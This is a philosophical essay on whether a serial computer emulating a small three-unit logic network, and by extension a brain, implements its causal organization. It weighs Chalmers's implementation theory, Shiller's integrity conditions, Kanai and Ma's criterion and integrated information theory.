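To carry out the line C2 := A xor B, the interpreter splits the text into its parts, finds the addresses of A and B in its list, fetches the two values, runs its own routine for "exclusive or", and stores the answer at C2's address. If each line takes 50 machine steps, the six lines of a network step take 300. Running the interpreter inside another one like it would raise the total to 15,000.

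### How implementation carries through the layers

The argument that the processor still implements the network combines two mappings, one from the processor's physical states to the interpreter's states and one from the interpreter's states to the network's. Applied in turn, they map physical states to network states. Suppose the cells are in a condition that maps to 110. The interpreter is then in a state that maps to 110, and its rules lead, after a few hundred steps, to a state that maps to 100. The processor reliably goes through the physical counterparts of those steps, so it ends in a condition that maps to 100. The same reasoning covers the other seven states. A further interpreter only adds another mapping, so implementation is in this sense transitive.

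Chalmers's definition relates a physical system to an abstract machine, and leaves open what it means for one abstract machine to implement another. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* summarizes work by Scheutz that suggests a way to fill this gap. An automaton N is at most as complex as an automaton M if every physical system that implements M also implements N. This relation is transitive by definition, so it only needs to be checked between neighboring layers.

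The condition that the program stay intact now applies to the interpreter too. Small errors also add up, so an interpreter that executes 99.9 percent of lines correctly completes about 99.4 percent of six-line network steps correctly. Each unit has its own region only if every layer keeps the units separate. This stack does, because unit A is variable A, which occupies a single memory cell as long as its address stays the same.

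In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers endorsed abstract state machines, a formalism due to the logician Yuri Gurevich that suits this kind of argument better than combinatorial state automata (CSAs) do. An abstract state machine's state assigns values to named locations, and one step can change many locations at once, with every rule reading the old values. The three lines A := B or C, B := A and C, C := A xor B are therefore correct as a single step, though they fail as a serial program. On the formalism's account of implementation, a low-level machine implements a high-level one if some of its states correspond to the high-level states and every high-level step matches some run of low-level steps.

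Sprevak argues that a real implementation of a Turing machine should realize the head, which holds the control states, and the tape, which holds the data, in physically distinct kinds of component. He objects that a CSA loses this distinction by putting both into one list. Chalmers replied that a machine may realize the head and the tape in one uniform array. Hobbyists have built Turing machines as patterns in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, and these seem to be real Turing machines. If Chalmers is right, an emulation can also keep the network's rules and its units' states in the same kind of memory.

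Some people find the consequences of transitivity hard to accept. A LessWrong discussion, *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, describes Simone, a simulated person who spends eons simulating somebody else by hand, and asks whether we must then accept simulations nested to any depth. One participant is willing to, and thinks an author could imagine a character so faithfully that the character would be conscious, probably by using the machinery of the author's own consciousness. By Chalmers's definition, Simone's case depends on whether she would reliably apply the right rule, for eons, to whatever state she found on the page. She would be a poor interpreter if she might get bored and skip a line. The author's character seems a weaker candidate, since the author's machinery need not contain separate parts for the character's states.

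Transitivity also leaves open which layer determines a system's cognitive properties, and it need not be the higher one. Chalmers considers the principle that if a system implements two finite-state automata, both sufficient for its behavior, and the more complex one implements the simpler, then its cognitive properties come from the simpler one and the rest is implementational detail. This principle would make the interpreter an implementational detail, but it would also mean that behavior alone fixes a system's cognitive properties, because any two finite-state automata with the same input–output behavior implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behavior. In the three-unit network, for example, if A is the only visible output, 010 and 011 produce the same output and both lead to 101, so a seven-state automaton could produce the same behavior. Chalmers concludes that anyone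 who wants to avoid behaviorism must give up either the principle or finite-state automata as the basis of cognition.

### Software that moves, removes or reuses things

Unlike the simplified stack above, real systems contain software that makes programs run faster or lets them share hardware, and this software may interfere with the mapping.

An operating system may move a program's data while the program runs, and it keeps a table of where everything is. Suppose the network is in state 100 and the system swaps the locations of A and B. Going by the old positions, the cells now hold 010, which should lead to 101. But the program finds its variables through the table, so the network goes to 001, as it should from 100. The transitions are therefore right if one follows the table, but wrong if each unit must keep one region throughout the run. Like the version with a pointer, this emulation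 fails the requirement of a fixed region for each unit. Each unit still has its own cell at any given moment, and the swap changes no unit's state and no rule. Whether a part can move and remain the same part depends on how strict a definition of implementation one accepts.

A compiler, which translates a program into machine code before it runs, can do more damage. An optimizing compiler drops whatever cannot affect the program's visible results. If it is given the network's starting state, 100, it can work out that B never turns on. A's rule then reduces to A' = C and C's rule to C' = A, so the compiled program swaps A and C at every step. Starting from 100, it alternates between 100 and 001, as the network does. But B has no cell, so the four states in which B is on have no physical counterpart. Of the other four, the program updates 000, 100 and 001 correctly but leaves 101 unchanged,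 whereas the network would go to 111. The program therefore fails both the requirement of a region for each unit and the counterfactual condition.

Merging units has milder effects in some cases. If the network has a fourth unit, D, with the same rule as A, a compiler may calculate "B or C" only once. If it stores the result in two cells, every conditional in the definition still holds, although cutting the link from B to A at the shared calculation also cuts the link from B to D. If it uses one cell for both units, turning D on also turns A on. The emulation then has no states in which A and D differ, and the same two conditions fail as before.

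These failures are consistent with transitivity, which requires each layer to implement the one above it. Compilers are required to preserve a program's visible results but not its internal states, so the compiled code may not implement the machine that the source code describes. One therefore cannot tell from an emulation's source code alone whether a computer running it implements the network, since the same code might do so when interpreted but not when compiled.

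A cache stores earlier results so that the program doesn't have to work them out again. Suppose the interpreter records the successor of every network state it has processed. After two steps it has stored that 100 leads to 001 and that 001 leads to 100, and from then on it only looks up the answers. If someone sets the cells to 111, it finds no entry, runs the six lines and gets 110. It makes the right transition from every state, and each unit has its own cell, so it still meets every condition in Chalmers's definition. But the mechanism has changed, because editing the third line to cut the link from A to C has no effect on a run that uses only stored answers. A cache that stores each unit's answers separately, indexed by the values of the two units that unit reads, comes closer to the network's organization, because one can still cut a single link by fixing one of the values used in the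 lookup. It would also be more useful for emulating a brain, whose total state presumably never recurs exactly.

A cache can also skip network steps. A network that starts in state 100 is in state 100 again after a thousand steps, so a program that has stored this result can output it without changing any cell. The transition conditionals then fail, because nothing in the machine goes from 100 to 001. At most, the machine implements a different automaton, one of whose steps corresponds to a thousand steps of the network.

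In time-sharing, an operating system runs two programs on one processor by switching between them. Suppose one program emulates the network of A, B and C, and the other emulates a separate network of X, Y and Z. The system must save the processor's registers at each switch. If it didn't save them just after the processor loaded A for C's update in state 100, and the other program left a 0 in that register, C would stay off and the network would be stuck in 000. When the registers are saved, every condition holds for both networks. Their steps take longer and end at irregular moments, but the definition includes no time limit.

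However, the machine might not implement the two networks as a combined system. Together they form a single automaton of six units that all update at once, and the machine implements this automaton only if its switching keeps both networks at the same step. If it runs ABC for a thousand network steps and then XYZ for a thousand, it implements each network but not the combined automaton.

### Two minds in one system

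Shagrir thinks one system could have two minds even without alternating between them. His argument starts from a gate, P, that distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). P's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Whether P computes "and" or "or" depends on which voltages count as 1.

| Inputs to P | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
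|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both readings are consistent and fit the gate's causal behavior. Unlike Putnam's labels for the rock, neither groups unrelated physical states together. Another gate, S, differs from P in that a single low input makes its output low. S computes "and" on both readings, but the readings can assign it different states, since 3 volts on every line counts as all 0s on one and all 1s on the other. A chain S, P, S, P computes four "ands" on one reading and "and, or, and, or" on the other.

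Shagrir argues that one could build a whole system from such gates. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, the system might have two different minds, or two copies of one mind in different states. One copy might see a red ball while the other sees a blue one.

The construction has a gap that can be filled. Shagrir describes a gate meant to compute "exclusive or" on one reading and "not both" on the other, but it gives the wrong answer on the second reading when both inputs are in the middle range. Three ranges also can't support two copies of "exclusive or", because when one input is high and the other is in the middle, one copy needs a high output and the other a low one. Two copies of the three-unit network therefore need something like four voltage levels, 0 to 3. In one copy a unit is 1 when its level is at least 2, and in the other when its level is odd. If A, B and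 C are at levels 2, 0 and 1, one copy is in 100 and the other in 001. The next levels are 1, 0 and 2, so each copy makes the right transition. Each copy has a separate region for each of its units, though both copies use the same three regions. Shagrir's conclusion then holds, but it is less strange, because each line now carries two independent signals, much as a time-shared processor does two independent jobs.

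Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have more than one mind. He suggests that a powerful enough future computer running two complex AI programs might be an example, and he does not find this very troubling. Shagrir does, for three reasons given in *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012). First, the additional minds would be deluded and have no effects, which raises the question of how anyone knows that their own mind is not one of them. Second, the result threatens the idea that the mental depends on the physical. Third, it threatens the claim that implementing an automaton can be the foundation of a computational science of the mind.

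Scheutz's further restriction on implementation does not exclude the unwanted mind. He requires the grouping of physical states to come from a fixed physical theory, such as circuit theory, and to fit the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure under that grouping. But as Shagrir points out, the automaton for a three-range gate is three-valued, and everything that implements it also implements both two-valued gates. The ordering that makes implementation transitive therefore allows both minds. Requiring the right connections to the outside world would mean that only the automaton that moves the arms counts, but then the automaton alone would no longer be enough for a mind. And if the arms had to be of a particular physical kind, a robot with metal arms could never match a human.

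This is a problem for the view that organization is enough for a mind, and it arises for parallel hardware as much as for serial. It does not count against the claim that a time-shared emulation has the network's organization, because a time-shared machine keeps the two programs' states in different cells, and each program can have its own inputs and outputs.

### The argument from universality

A universal machine can simulate any other computer, given the right program and enough memory. Some people infer that it can also reproduce any causal structure. This argument appears in *Shawn Mikula on Brain Preservation Protocols and Extensions*, an online discussion of the neuroscientist Shawn Mikula's work on preserving whole mouse brains so that their wiring can be traced. Mikula had said that a conventional computer does not reproduce the causal structure of neural interactions. One commenter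 replied that if some unusual computer could reproduce it, a conventional one could too, by simulating the unusual computer.

As it stands, this argument assumes what it needs to prove. Universality, like the equivalence proofs for models of computation, concerns results, not methods, and Mikula denies that simulation preserves causal structure. The compiled program that exchanges A and C shows how a machine can get the results of a run without reproducing its causal organization. A defender of the commenter would have to show, layer by layer, that the simulation implements the unusual computer rather than merely matching its output.

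Mikula explained in the discussion that he meant the causal structure of the hardware, not of the simulated units. He granted that voltages in one part of a computer's memory cause changes in another. But a diagram of where and when the events in the computer occur would look nothing like one for a brain, and he thought consciousness depends on that structure. He allowed that a different computer architecture might have it. Another participant answered that two things have the same causal structure if they have the same counterfactual dependencies, whatever happens at lower levels. By that standard, Mikula's example of an animated image that replays one second of a brain's activity fails, as the tape machine did.

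Mikula is right that the space-time diagrams differ, but requiring them to match would exclude too much. The diagram also changes if someone lengthens the network's wires or slows its clock, and no two brains have quite the same diagram. Mikula would need to say which features of the diagram matter, and simultaneity is an obvious candidate.

Another worry is that if voltages in the bottom layer account for everything that happens in the computer, emulated unit A causes nothing. Sloman (1998), in *Supervenience and Implementation*, argues that virtual machines have causal powers even though the physical machines that run them are causally complete. He starts with compilers, text editors and operating systems, which are not mysterious because engineers know how to build them, and extends the lesson to minds in brains. Sloman and the philosopher Ron Chrisley (2003) developed this into a form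 of functionalism based on virtual machines, in which many parts of a mind run at once and affect one another, including parts with no direct link to behavior. Scheutz (2014), in *Virtual Machines*, likewise treats the mind–body problem as an instance of a more general question, how a virtual machine made of interacting functional units can run on other virtual or physical machines.

In the emulation, turning A off in state 100 changes C, however many interpreters run underneath. Someone who dismisses this dependence because voltages are the real causes should also dismiss the influence of one neuron on another, since atoms are the real causes there. This defense seems good, but it applies equally to every layer, so it cannot show that the network's layer is the one a mind needs.

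### A serial machine on a parallel brain

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reversed the layers in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), describing the conscious mind as something like a serial virtual machine that runs on the brain's parallel hardware. He called it a Joycean machine, after James Joyce's depiction of the stream of consciousness. *Dennett recants* (2017), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, quotes him as still holding that the brain simulates a serial machine, and noting that serial computers can run virtual parallel ones. The post calls the view pretty hopeless and says it fits badly with Dennett's statement that the brain is certainly not a digital computer running binary code.

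If Dennett is right that the mind is a serial virtual machine (the "Joycean machine") running on the brain's parallel network, then a serial emulation of a brain has a serial processor running the network, which in turn runs the Joycean machine. By transitivity, the processor would implement the Joycean machine too. In principle, the Joycean machine could also run directly on the processor, without the network, so showing that the emulation lacks the network's organization would not be enough to show that it lacks a mind.

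A virtual machine may not be fully independent of what it runs on, however. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, on Dennett's book of that name, points out that the Joycean machine needs the right sort of low-level noise from whatever it runs on to produce the right kinds of variation. Algorithms can use randomness of a specified sort, so an emulation could supply the noise. But it would have to be programmed to do so, because a computer's hardware is designed to keep its own noise from reaching the programs it runs.

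## Stricter conditions on what counts as an implementation

By Chalmers's definition, the emulation that copies its results back into cells A, B and C implements the network's combinatorial state automaton (CSA), at least at the grain of network steps. Some philosophers think this definition counts too many systems as implementations, and they propose stricter conditions. A few of these conditions would exclude a parallel digital machine as well as the serial one. Whether the serial machine meets others depends on which version of the program it runs.

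### Whether a computer only mirrors causal structure

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, accepts that computers can model and help explain almost any causal system, but denies that running the right computation is enough for a mind. A computer can simulate the solar system as closely as we like, but it contains no planets that move or attract one another. Its causal structure is that of hardware executing an algorithm, not that of a solar system. It mirrors the planets only in the formal sense that people can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for them. Similarly, the equation x² + y² = r² describes the shape of a circle but is not itself round.

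Nobody confuses a simulated heart with an artificial one, since only the artificial heart pumps blood. Harnad thinks people miss the same distinction in the case of minds because cognition is visible only to whoever is doing the thinking. He allows that a synthetic device without neurons might think, but he claims that some physical, noncomputational properties may be essential. He does not say which ones.

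Chalmers answers that a program has no causal structure of its own, but a machine that implements it does. He has made the same point against Searle by comparing programs to recipes. A recipe consists of symbols, which can't crumble, but a cake made from it can. The equation of a circle doesn't cause anything, whereas in the emulation the voltage in cell A helps determine whether cell C goes on, and would do so even if nobody ever interpreted the cells.

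Harnad could accept all this and still say that the emulation has the wrong kind of causes. Chalmers agrees that a computer's causes are the wrong kind for gravity, flight and digestion, because these are not organizational invariants. He and Harnad disagree about whether minds are organizational invariants, and the example of the planets cannot settle that.

Harnad's objection also gives no reason to treat a serial machine worse than a parallel one. If the three-unit network consists of logic gates, both it and the emulation are digital hardware holding voltages. The objection is stronger against an emulated brain, since neurons have a chemistry that the computer lacks. But a parallel machine with a separate digital chip for every neuron would lack that chemistry too.

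### Shiller's conditions on parts

Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, is more sympathetic to the idea that organization produces consciousness, but asks what it takes for a machine to really have that organization. One of his imaginary machines, the Number Mapper, stores the total state of a human brain as one enormous number. On each cycle it looks up that number, together with another that encodes sensory input, and replaces it with the number for the brain's next state. If we define "this neuron is firing" as "the number is on this very long list", the machine seems to have all the brain's parts. Shiller doubts that it would be conscious.

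With three units, the Number Mapper is equivalent to the eight-position wheel, which Chalmers excludes by requiring a distinct region for each component. Shiller is wary of that requirement because human brains might not meet it either. He concludes more generally that parts need "integrity", meaning some unity and existence apart from the roles they play, and he lists seven ways computers may lack it. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, focus on three conditions that Shiller later defended.

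The first condition limits what Shiller calls material complexity. The relation between a system's physical materials and the parts that play the roles must be fairly direct. One can learn a good deal about an army from satellite pictures of its soldiers and equipment, but the state of a corporation depends on debts, contracts and expectations recorded in many different places. Shiller thinks brains are more like armies and computers more like corporations.

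If the copying program runs directly on a processor, it meets the stricter conditions fairly well for individual units, since unit A is on exactly when a particular memory cell holds 1. It meets them less well for the links between units. The link from A to C can be found in the wired network by following a wire, but finding it in the emulation requires reading the program. An ordinary laptop adds further steps, because items at adjacent addresses in the program may be far apart in physical memory.

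A program can make the relation even less direct. Suppose it reverses the code for A and C on every second network step, so that 1 means "off" and 0 means "on". While the network alternates between 100 and 001, the three cells hold 100 the whole time. The program can still make the right transition from all eight states, but someone watching only those cells would see no change. Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions already counts against this version, because the states of A and C both depend on the same record of which code is in use.

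Shiller's second condition, causal integration, requires parts to play their roles through their own causal powers. Dung and Kersten illustrate it with a bomb, whose effects come from its own chemistry, and a book, whose effects depend on how readers respond. Neurons release chemicals that act directly on their neighbors, whereas stored data stay where they are until a processor loads them, changes them and writes them back.

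This condition bears most directly on serial emulation. Three chips that share a memory would meet it, since each computes its own next state, but the emulation's memory cells would not. The cells are not completely passive, because the voltage in cell A determines what appears on the bus, but the ink in a book also determines what the reader sees, and it does not compute its own next state.

One could try to give unit A causal powers by counting the processor as part of it. The processor would then also be part of B and C, so the units would overlap. If the processor belonged to A only while computing A's next state, A would gain and lose most of its material during every network step. That would violate Shiller's third condition, continuity, which requires the same material to play a given role over time.

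The copying program otherwise satisfies continuity during a run because unit A always occupies the same cell, but the version with a pointer does not, because A alternates between two cells. The table applies the three conditions to several machines, counting the memory cells but not the processor as the emulated units.

| Machine | Direct relation between material and units? | Units act through their own powers? | Same material throughout a run? |
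|---|---|---|---|
| Wired network | yes | yes | yes |
| Three chips sharing a memory | mostly | yes | yes |
| Copying program on a bare processor | for states, but not for links | no | yes |
| Pointer program on a bare processor | less direct | no | no |
| Copying program whose data the operating system moves | no | no | no |

Using a single processor avoids another of Shiller's seven worries, which concerns systems that assign each layer of a neural network to whichever processor is free. While one layer is running in such a system, there may be no fact yet about which hardware will run the next.

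In a later paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Shiller also gives a definition on which the hardware responsible for a computation's parts must belong mainly to one computational system. A processor that divides its time among many unrelated programs would not meet this requirement, but one that runs only the emulation would, even though A, B and C take turns using it.

Shiller finds the argument from integrity alone somewhat weak for each of his conditions, and is ambivalent about how much most of them matter. His imaginary machines tend to violate several conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which violation is responsible for the intuition that they are not conscious. This seriously limits their use in judging a serial emulation. The Number Mapper has nothing that corresponds to an individual neuron, whereas the copying program has a separate cell for every unit and clearly fails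 only causal integration. Someone can therefore be confident that the Number Mapper has no experiences and still have no firm view about the emulation.

### Dung and Kersten's reply

Dung and Kersten use the term "implementationalism" for the view that the right computation may be enough for consciousness, but ordinary computers cannot really implement it. They think this view faces a dilemma. If Shiller's conditions apply to all computation, then laptops do not compute, although any acceptable theory of implementation has to count them as computers. If the conditions apply only to the computations involved in consciousness, they seem arbitrary, just as it would be strange to have one account of what it takes for wood to make up a house and another for concrete.

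They argue that implementationalists combine two kinds of intuition that do not support each other. The worry that rocks might implement every computation justifies some limits on implementation, but mild limits are enough to deal with it. The intuition that a strange machine would not be conscious, even though it performs the right computation, is evidence against the view that computation is enough for consciousness. It does not show that the machine fails to perform the computation.

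The first half of the dilemma seems weaker than the second. A machine may implement one automaton without implementing another. The processor's registers and circuits are permanent pieces of hardware that act through their own powers, so a laptop could satisfy Shiller's conditions for its basic machine instructions and fail them for the three-unit network. It would still be a computer, but we would have to deny that it implements most of what its software describes, including spreadsheets and virtual machines. That is hard to accept, but not as hard as denying that laptops compute at all.

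The second half undermines the attempt to derive strict conditions from a general theory of computation, but it doesn't show that the emulation is conscious. Dung and Kersten recognize that someone who shares Shiller's intuitions can give up the claim that computation is enough for consciousness. Campero and colleagues likewise distinguish challenges to computational functionalism that leave digital consciousness possible from challenges to digital consciousness itself.

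Dung and Kersten prefer a mechanistic account of computation associated with Gualtiero Piccinini. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism that has a function and processes its states according to a rule that different physical materials could follow. They think Chalmers's kind of account is too liberal, because one could also map the causal transitions of weather systems to computational states. The serial emulation easily meets the mechanistic conditions, because its memory cells have two stable states and engineers built the processor to change them according to rules.

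They also argue that the mechanistic account explains why Shiller's conditions seem attractive. A mechanism's parts must do something if they are to explain its behavior, and in simple cases they must stay the same long enough to do it regularly. But the account is less demanding than Shiller's conditions, and under it even a book and its readers could together perform a computation.

Piccinini's account ties a mechanism's function to the goals of organisms, including the people who design machines. Shiller points out a problem with requiring this for consciousness. If an exact copy of a laptop formed by chance in empty space, it would have no purpose, so perhaps it would not be a computer. It would be odd if consciousness depended on a thing's history in this way. The mechanistic account may therefore describe computers well without being the right test for minds.

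### Kanai and Ma's criterion

Kanai and Ma impose stricter conditions without requiring any particular material. They ask whether the states in a mapping are the system's own. A grouping of physical states counts as intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

- Physical causes within the system take it from one group to another.
- Interventions change the groups and what one can read from the system in regular ways.
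- Renaming the variables does not change the resulting structure.
- Causal roles, not assigned meanings, distinguish the groups.
- The present group, together with any input and intervention, determines the next group.

The emulation's eight groups, one for each combination of contents of cells A, B and C, seem to meet these conditions when examined at the start of each network step. The difference between a stored 0 and a stored 1 is real for the machine, because its circuits respond differently to the two whatever anyone calls them. But the last condition fails when the groups are examined at every machine step, because the same contents can lead to different states depending on whether the machine is in the middle of copying or at the start of a network step.

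One system then realizes another's organization when their states, inputs, interventions and readouts correspond one to one and the correspondence preserves what leads to what. The three-unit network has no inputs, so the main requirement is:

h(Δ_N(s, a)) = Δ_E(h(s), k(a))

Here s is a state of the network, a is an intervention on it, h pairs the network's states with the emulation's, and k pairs their interventions. Δ_N and Δ_E give the next state of the network and of the emulation. For example, if someone turns B on when the network is in state 100, the network's next state is 100. The matching intervention is to write 1 into cell B when the processor is at the first line, and the cells also end the step at 100. A similar requirement covers everything one could read from the two systems afterward, including the states of individual parts. The system must also include any part of the body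 or surroundings that belongs to the organization in question.

Kanai and Ma illustrate the criterion with two on–off units, x and y, an input u, and the update rules x' = y and y' = x xor u. A machine with a lasting register for each unit realizes this organization. Kanai and Ma do not say whether the machine updates the registers together or in turn, but a serial machine could apply the rules using double buffering. A layered circuit with a new copy of x and y for every step produces the same outputs but does not realize the organization. Holding y fixed requires a change to one register in the machine, but coordinated changes to a series of parts in the circuit.

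The same test separates two versions of the serial emulation. Holding unit B on in the network, starting from 100, changes the state to 110, where it stays. Holding cell B at 1 in the copying version has the same result. In the pointer version, B has a cell in each bank, and holding only the first at 1 produces 110, 100, 011 and 101 in successive steps. Matching the network requires holding both cells. The pointer version therefore fails in a small way for the same reason as the layered circuit, unless "B's current cell" counts as a single part.

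Kanai and Ma also use their criterion to answer Maudlin. Under it, a part that supports what the system would do in other circumstances counts only if it is active in producing what the system actually does. This excludes Olympia's idle copies of Klara but includes the copying program, which uses all three cells at every network step.

The condition is harder to apply to the version that stores each unit's rule as a list of answers, because whether a part is active depends on how one divides the system and how long one watches it. In the usual run the processor leaves half of these answers unread, so this version seems to fail the condition, although it satisfies Chalmers's definition. It would pass if each list counted as one part, because the processor reads something from every list at every step. A brain raises the same difficulty, since some of its synapses may be idle throughout a short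 experience.

If consciousness depends on the intrinsic organization that Kanai and Ma describe, any system with the same organization has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. Because no machine could match a real brain exactly, they also give an approximate version. This version assumes that a small difference in organization makes at most a proportionately small difference in experience.

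Someone who denies that a simulation is conscious must either reject the link between consciousness and fine-grained causal organization, or identify a structure that the simulation lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. Calling the machine a simulation is not enough. Harnad appeals to dynamic properties but does not specify them, so he does not identify such a structure. Shiller's condition of causal integration identifies something that the serial emulation lacks, but it still needs an explanation of why a unit must update itself instead of having a processor update it.

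Kanai and Ma say that whether a stored-program computer realizes the relevant organization depends on both its hardware and its virtual machines. They do not claim to have shown that consciousness is computational. The copying program appears to satisfy their criterion for three units, but this establishes very little about a program for a brain, because nobody has yet specified the brain's relevant organization.

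### Whether the experience would be unique and intrinsic

It may also be unclear which organization a machine has. *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012) points out that matter is organized at many levels of space and time. Anyone who attributes mental life to a machine on the basis of its formal structure therefore needs a principled way to choose the level at which that structure is supposed to exist. For a simulated network, this leads to the objection that its experience would be neither unique nor intrinsic, because the same hardware would fit several descriptions and an outside observer would have to choose among them.

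The three-unit emulation fits more than one description. One alternative replaces unit A with a unit P, which is on when exactly one of A and B is on. The cells still determine the values of P, B and C, and each combination still has a definite successor. The rule for C becomes C' = P, and B's next state now depends partly on its own present state, which it never does in the original network. States 100 and 001 keep the same labels, so the usual run looks identical under both descriptions.

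Chalmers can reject this second description because P and B both depend on cell B and so do not have separate regions. Kanai and Ma have more difficulty, because they allow that a system's real units might be combinations of its physical elements. They would have to show that the machine's own dynamics favor A over P. Changing B alone decides between the descriptions, because it requires changing one cell in the first description but both A and B in the second, to keep P fixed. Comparing a change to A alone with a change to P alone does not help, because both mean changing only cell A.

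The wired network allows the same redescription, so the lack of uniqueness at this level is not a problem specific to serial machines. The emulation has additional levels, such as the program's lines and the processor's instructions, but the wired network also has transistors below its units. Having several levels does not make any of them a matter of interpretation. The two values of a memory cell and the processor's return to the first line are physical facts about the emulation, so its organization at the level of network steps has a good claim to be intrinsic even though it is not unique.

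Kanai and Ma allow that one system might support consciousness at several grains at once, whereas integrated information theory allows only one. If several grains can support consciousness, the emulation could share the network's experience at the grain of network steps, whatever happens at the grain of instructions. But Kanai and Ma leave open which criterion should pick out the relevant grain. Without one, we cannot tell from their account whether the grain at which the serial emulation matches the network is the one that matters for experience.

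## Measuring the emulation with integrated information theory

Kanai and Ma leave open which grain matters for experience. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, has a rule for choosing one. The theory starts from five features that its supporters find in every experience: it exists for its own subject, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure. They then look for the same features in physical systems, using only facts about what affects what. The theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects inside such a system, so one can in principle calculate whether an emulation shares a network's experience.

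### How to calculate φ

The first step is to put the system into each of its possible states and record how likely each next state is, which gives the eight-row table for the three-unit network. The second is to find the previous state and the next state that the system in its current state picks out most strongly. The third is to cut the system into parts, replace whatever crosses the cut with random values, and measure how much less strongly the system picks out those two states. On the effect side, the loss is p × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability of the next state in the intact system and q is its probability after the cut.

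Integrated information, φ, is the loss at the least damaging cut, after adjusting for how many connections each cut could sever. It is also the smaller of the losses for causes and for effects, so a system counts as a single whole only if every cut produces a loss for both.

The network in state 100 goes to 001 with certainty, so p is 1. The table shows the effect of six cuts.

| Connections replaced with coin flips | Chance of still reaching 001 | Loss in bits |
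|---|---|---|
| Everything into A | 1/4 | 2 |
| Everything into B | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Everything into C | 1/2 | 1 |
| Everything out of A | 1/2 | 1 |
| Everything out of B | 1/4 | 2 |
| Everything out of C | 1/4 | 2 |

Random inputs to B lose little information, because "and" gives 0 for three of the four combinations. Cuts that sever more connections also lose at least 0.42 bits. On the cause side, the state 100 could have come from 110 or 001, and the smallest loss is about 0.21 bits. The network's φ is therefore above zero. No single unit or pair of units has a φ above zero when the rest count as background, so the three units form what the theory calls a complex, a set with greater φ than any set that overlaps it. According to the theory, only complexes have experiences.

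A second quantity, capital Φ, measures how much causal structure a complex has. It sums the contributions of all the complex's subsets and the relations among them, and is supposed to correspond to the amount of consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), which sets out the version of φ used above, compares three small systems that behave identically but have different internal connections. One forms a three-unit complex with a Φ of 21.01. Another has a φ of zero because its connections run from unit A to units B and C, and none run back.

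The calculation covers every state the system could be in, so idle parts can affect the result. B contributes to the network's φ even though it stays off for the whole run. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that the theory predicts a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could fire, but not if something has disabled it. This contradicts Maudlin's assumption that experience depends only on physical activity, so under this theory an emulation's idle memory is no objection to the emulation.

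### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: Here, There and Everywhere?*, argued that a computer simulating every neuron and synapse of a brain would experience nothing, just as a simulated star does not bend the space around the computer. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, similarly wrote that a simulation has no causal structure of its own because it is virtual. This part of the argument is no stronger than Harnad's example of the simulated planets. But Tononi and Koch also accepted that the physical computer is as real as a brain, and that one should assess its actual components. They expected the computer to break up into many small complexes.

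*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) describes a stored-program computer of 117 gates that simulates PQRS, a system of four logic gates. The computer keeps a table of PQRS's transitions in its program registers and the present state in four data registers, one for each of PQRS's gates. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among signals, uses the present state to find the next one in the table. Buffer units hold the result until a clock allows the data registers to change, which is double buffering in hardware. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one transition of PQRS.

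| | PQRS | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per transition of PQRS | 1 | 8 |
| φ of the whole | above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | high for its size | 6 or less for each complex |

The computer's fragments include memory registers and the clock. Marshall and colleagues report that the result holds across the system's states and also when the computer simulates a second target, four units that follow Rule 110, a rule for cellular automata. The second target's causal structure is very different from that of PQRS, but the computer's fragments remain as simple as before. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that the fragments would have the same structures whatever the computer simulated.

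The φ of zero for the whole computer is less informative than it looks. In the serial emulation, the program cells affect the processor but nothing affects them. Cutting any connections into those cells would therefore change nothing, which is enough to make φ zero for the whole machine. A clock that drives the other parts without responding to them has the same effect. Adding one to the wired network would also make φ zero for the two together. It matters more that no large part of the computer forms a complex either.

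Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the computer's modular design and its bottlenecks, such as a shared memory and bus. φ depends on the least damaging cut, and a cut does little damage when the parts it separates interact only through a narrow path.

The 117-gate computer differs somewhat from the emulation that does best on the earlier tests. Like the lookup program for the three-unit network, it looks up the whole next state in a table, so the machine probably has no single place where one could cut the link between two simulated gates. A calculation for a machine running the double-buffered program would be a better test. Still, the bottleneck explanation does not depend on the table, and Marshall and colleagues extend their conclusion to conventional computers of any size.

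### Why coarser grains do not rescue the emulation

A defender of the emulation could reply that φ should be measured at a coarser grain than the gates. Suppose that, in the program that copies its results back, we treat cells A, B and C as the units and a whole network step as one update. The transition probabilities are then the same as the network's, so the formula gives the same φ.

The theory does allow coarser grains. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016) showed that a system can have more integrated information at a coarse grain than at a fine one. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026) gives the example of two "and" gates that each give the wrong output with a probability of about p. If p is between roughly 0.1 and 0.5, φ is greater when the pair counts as one unit than as two.

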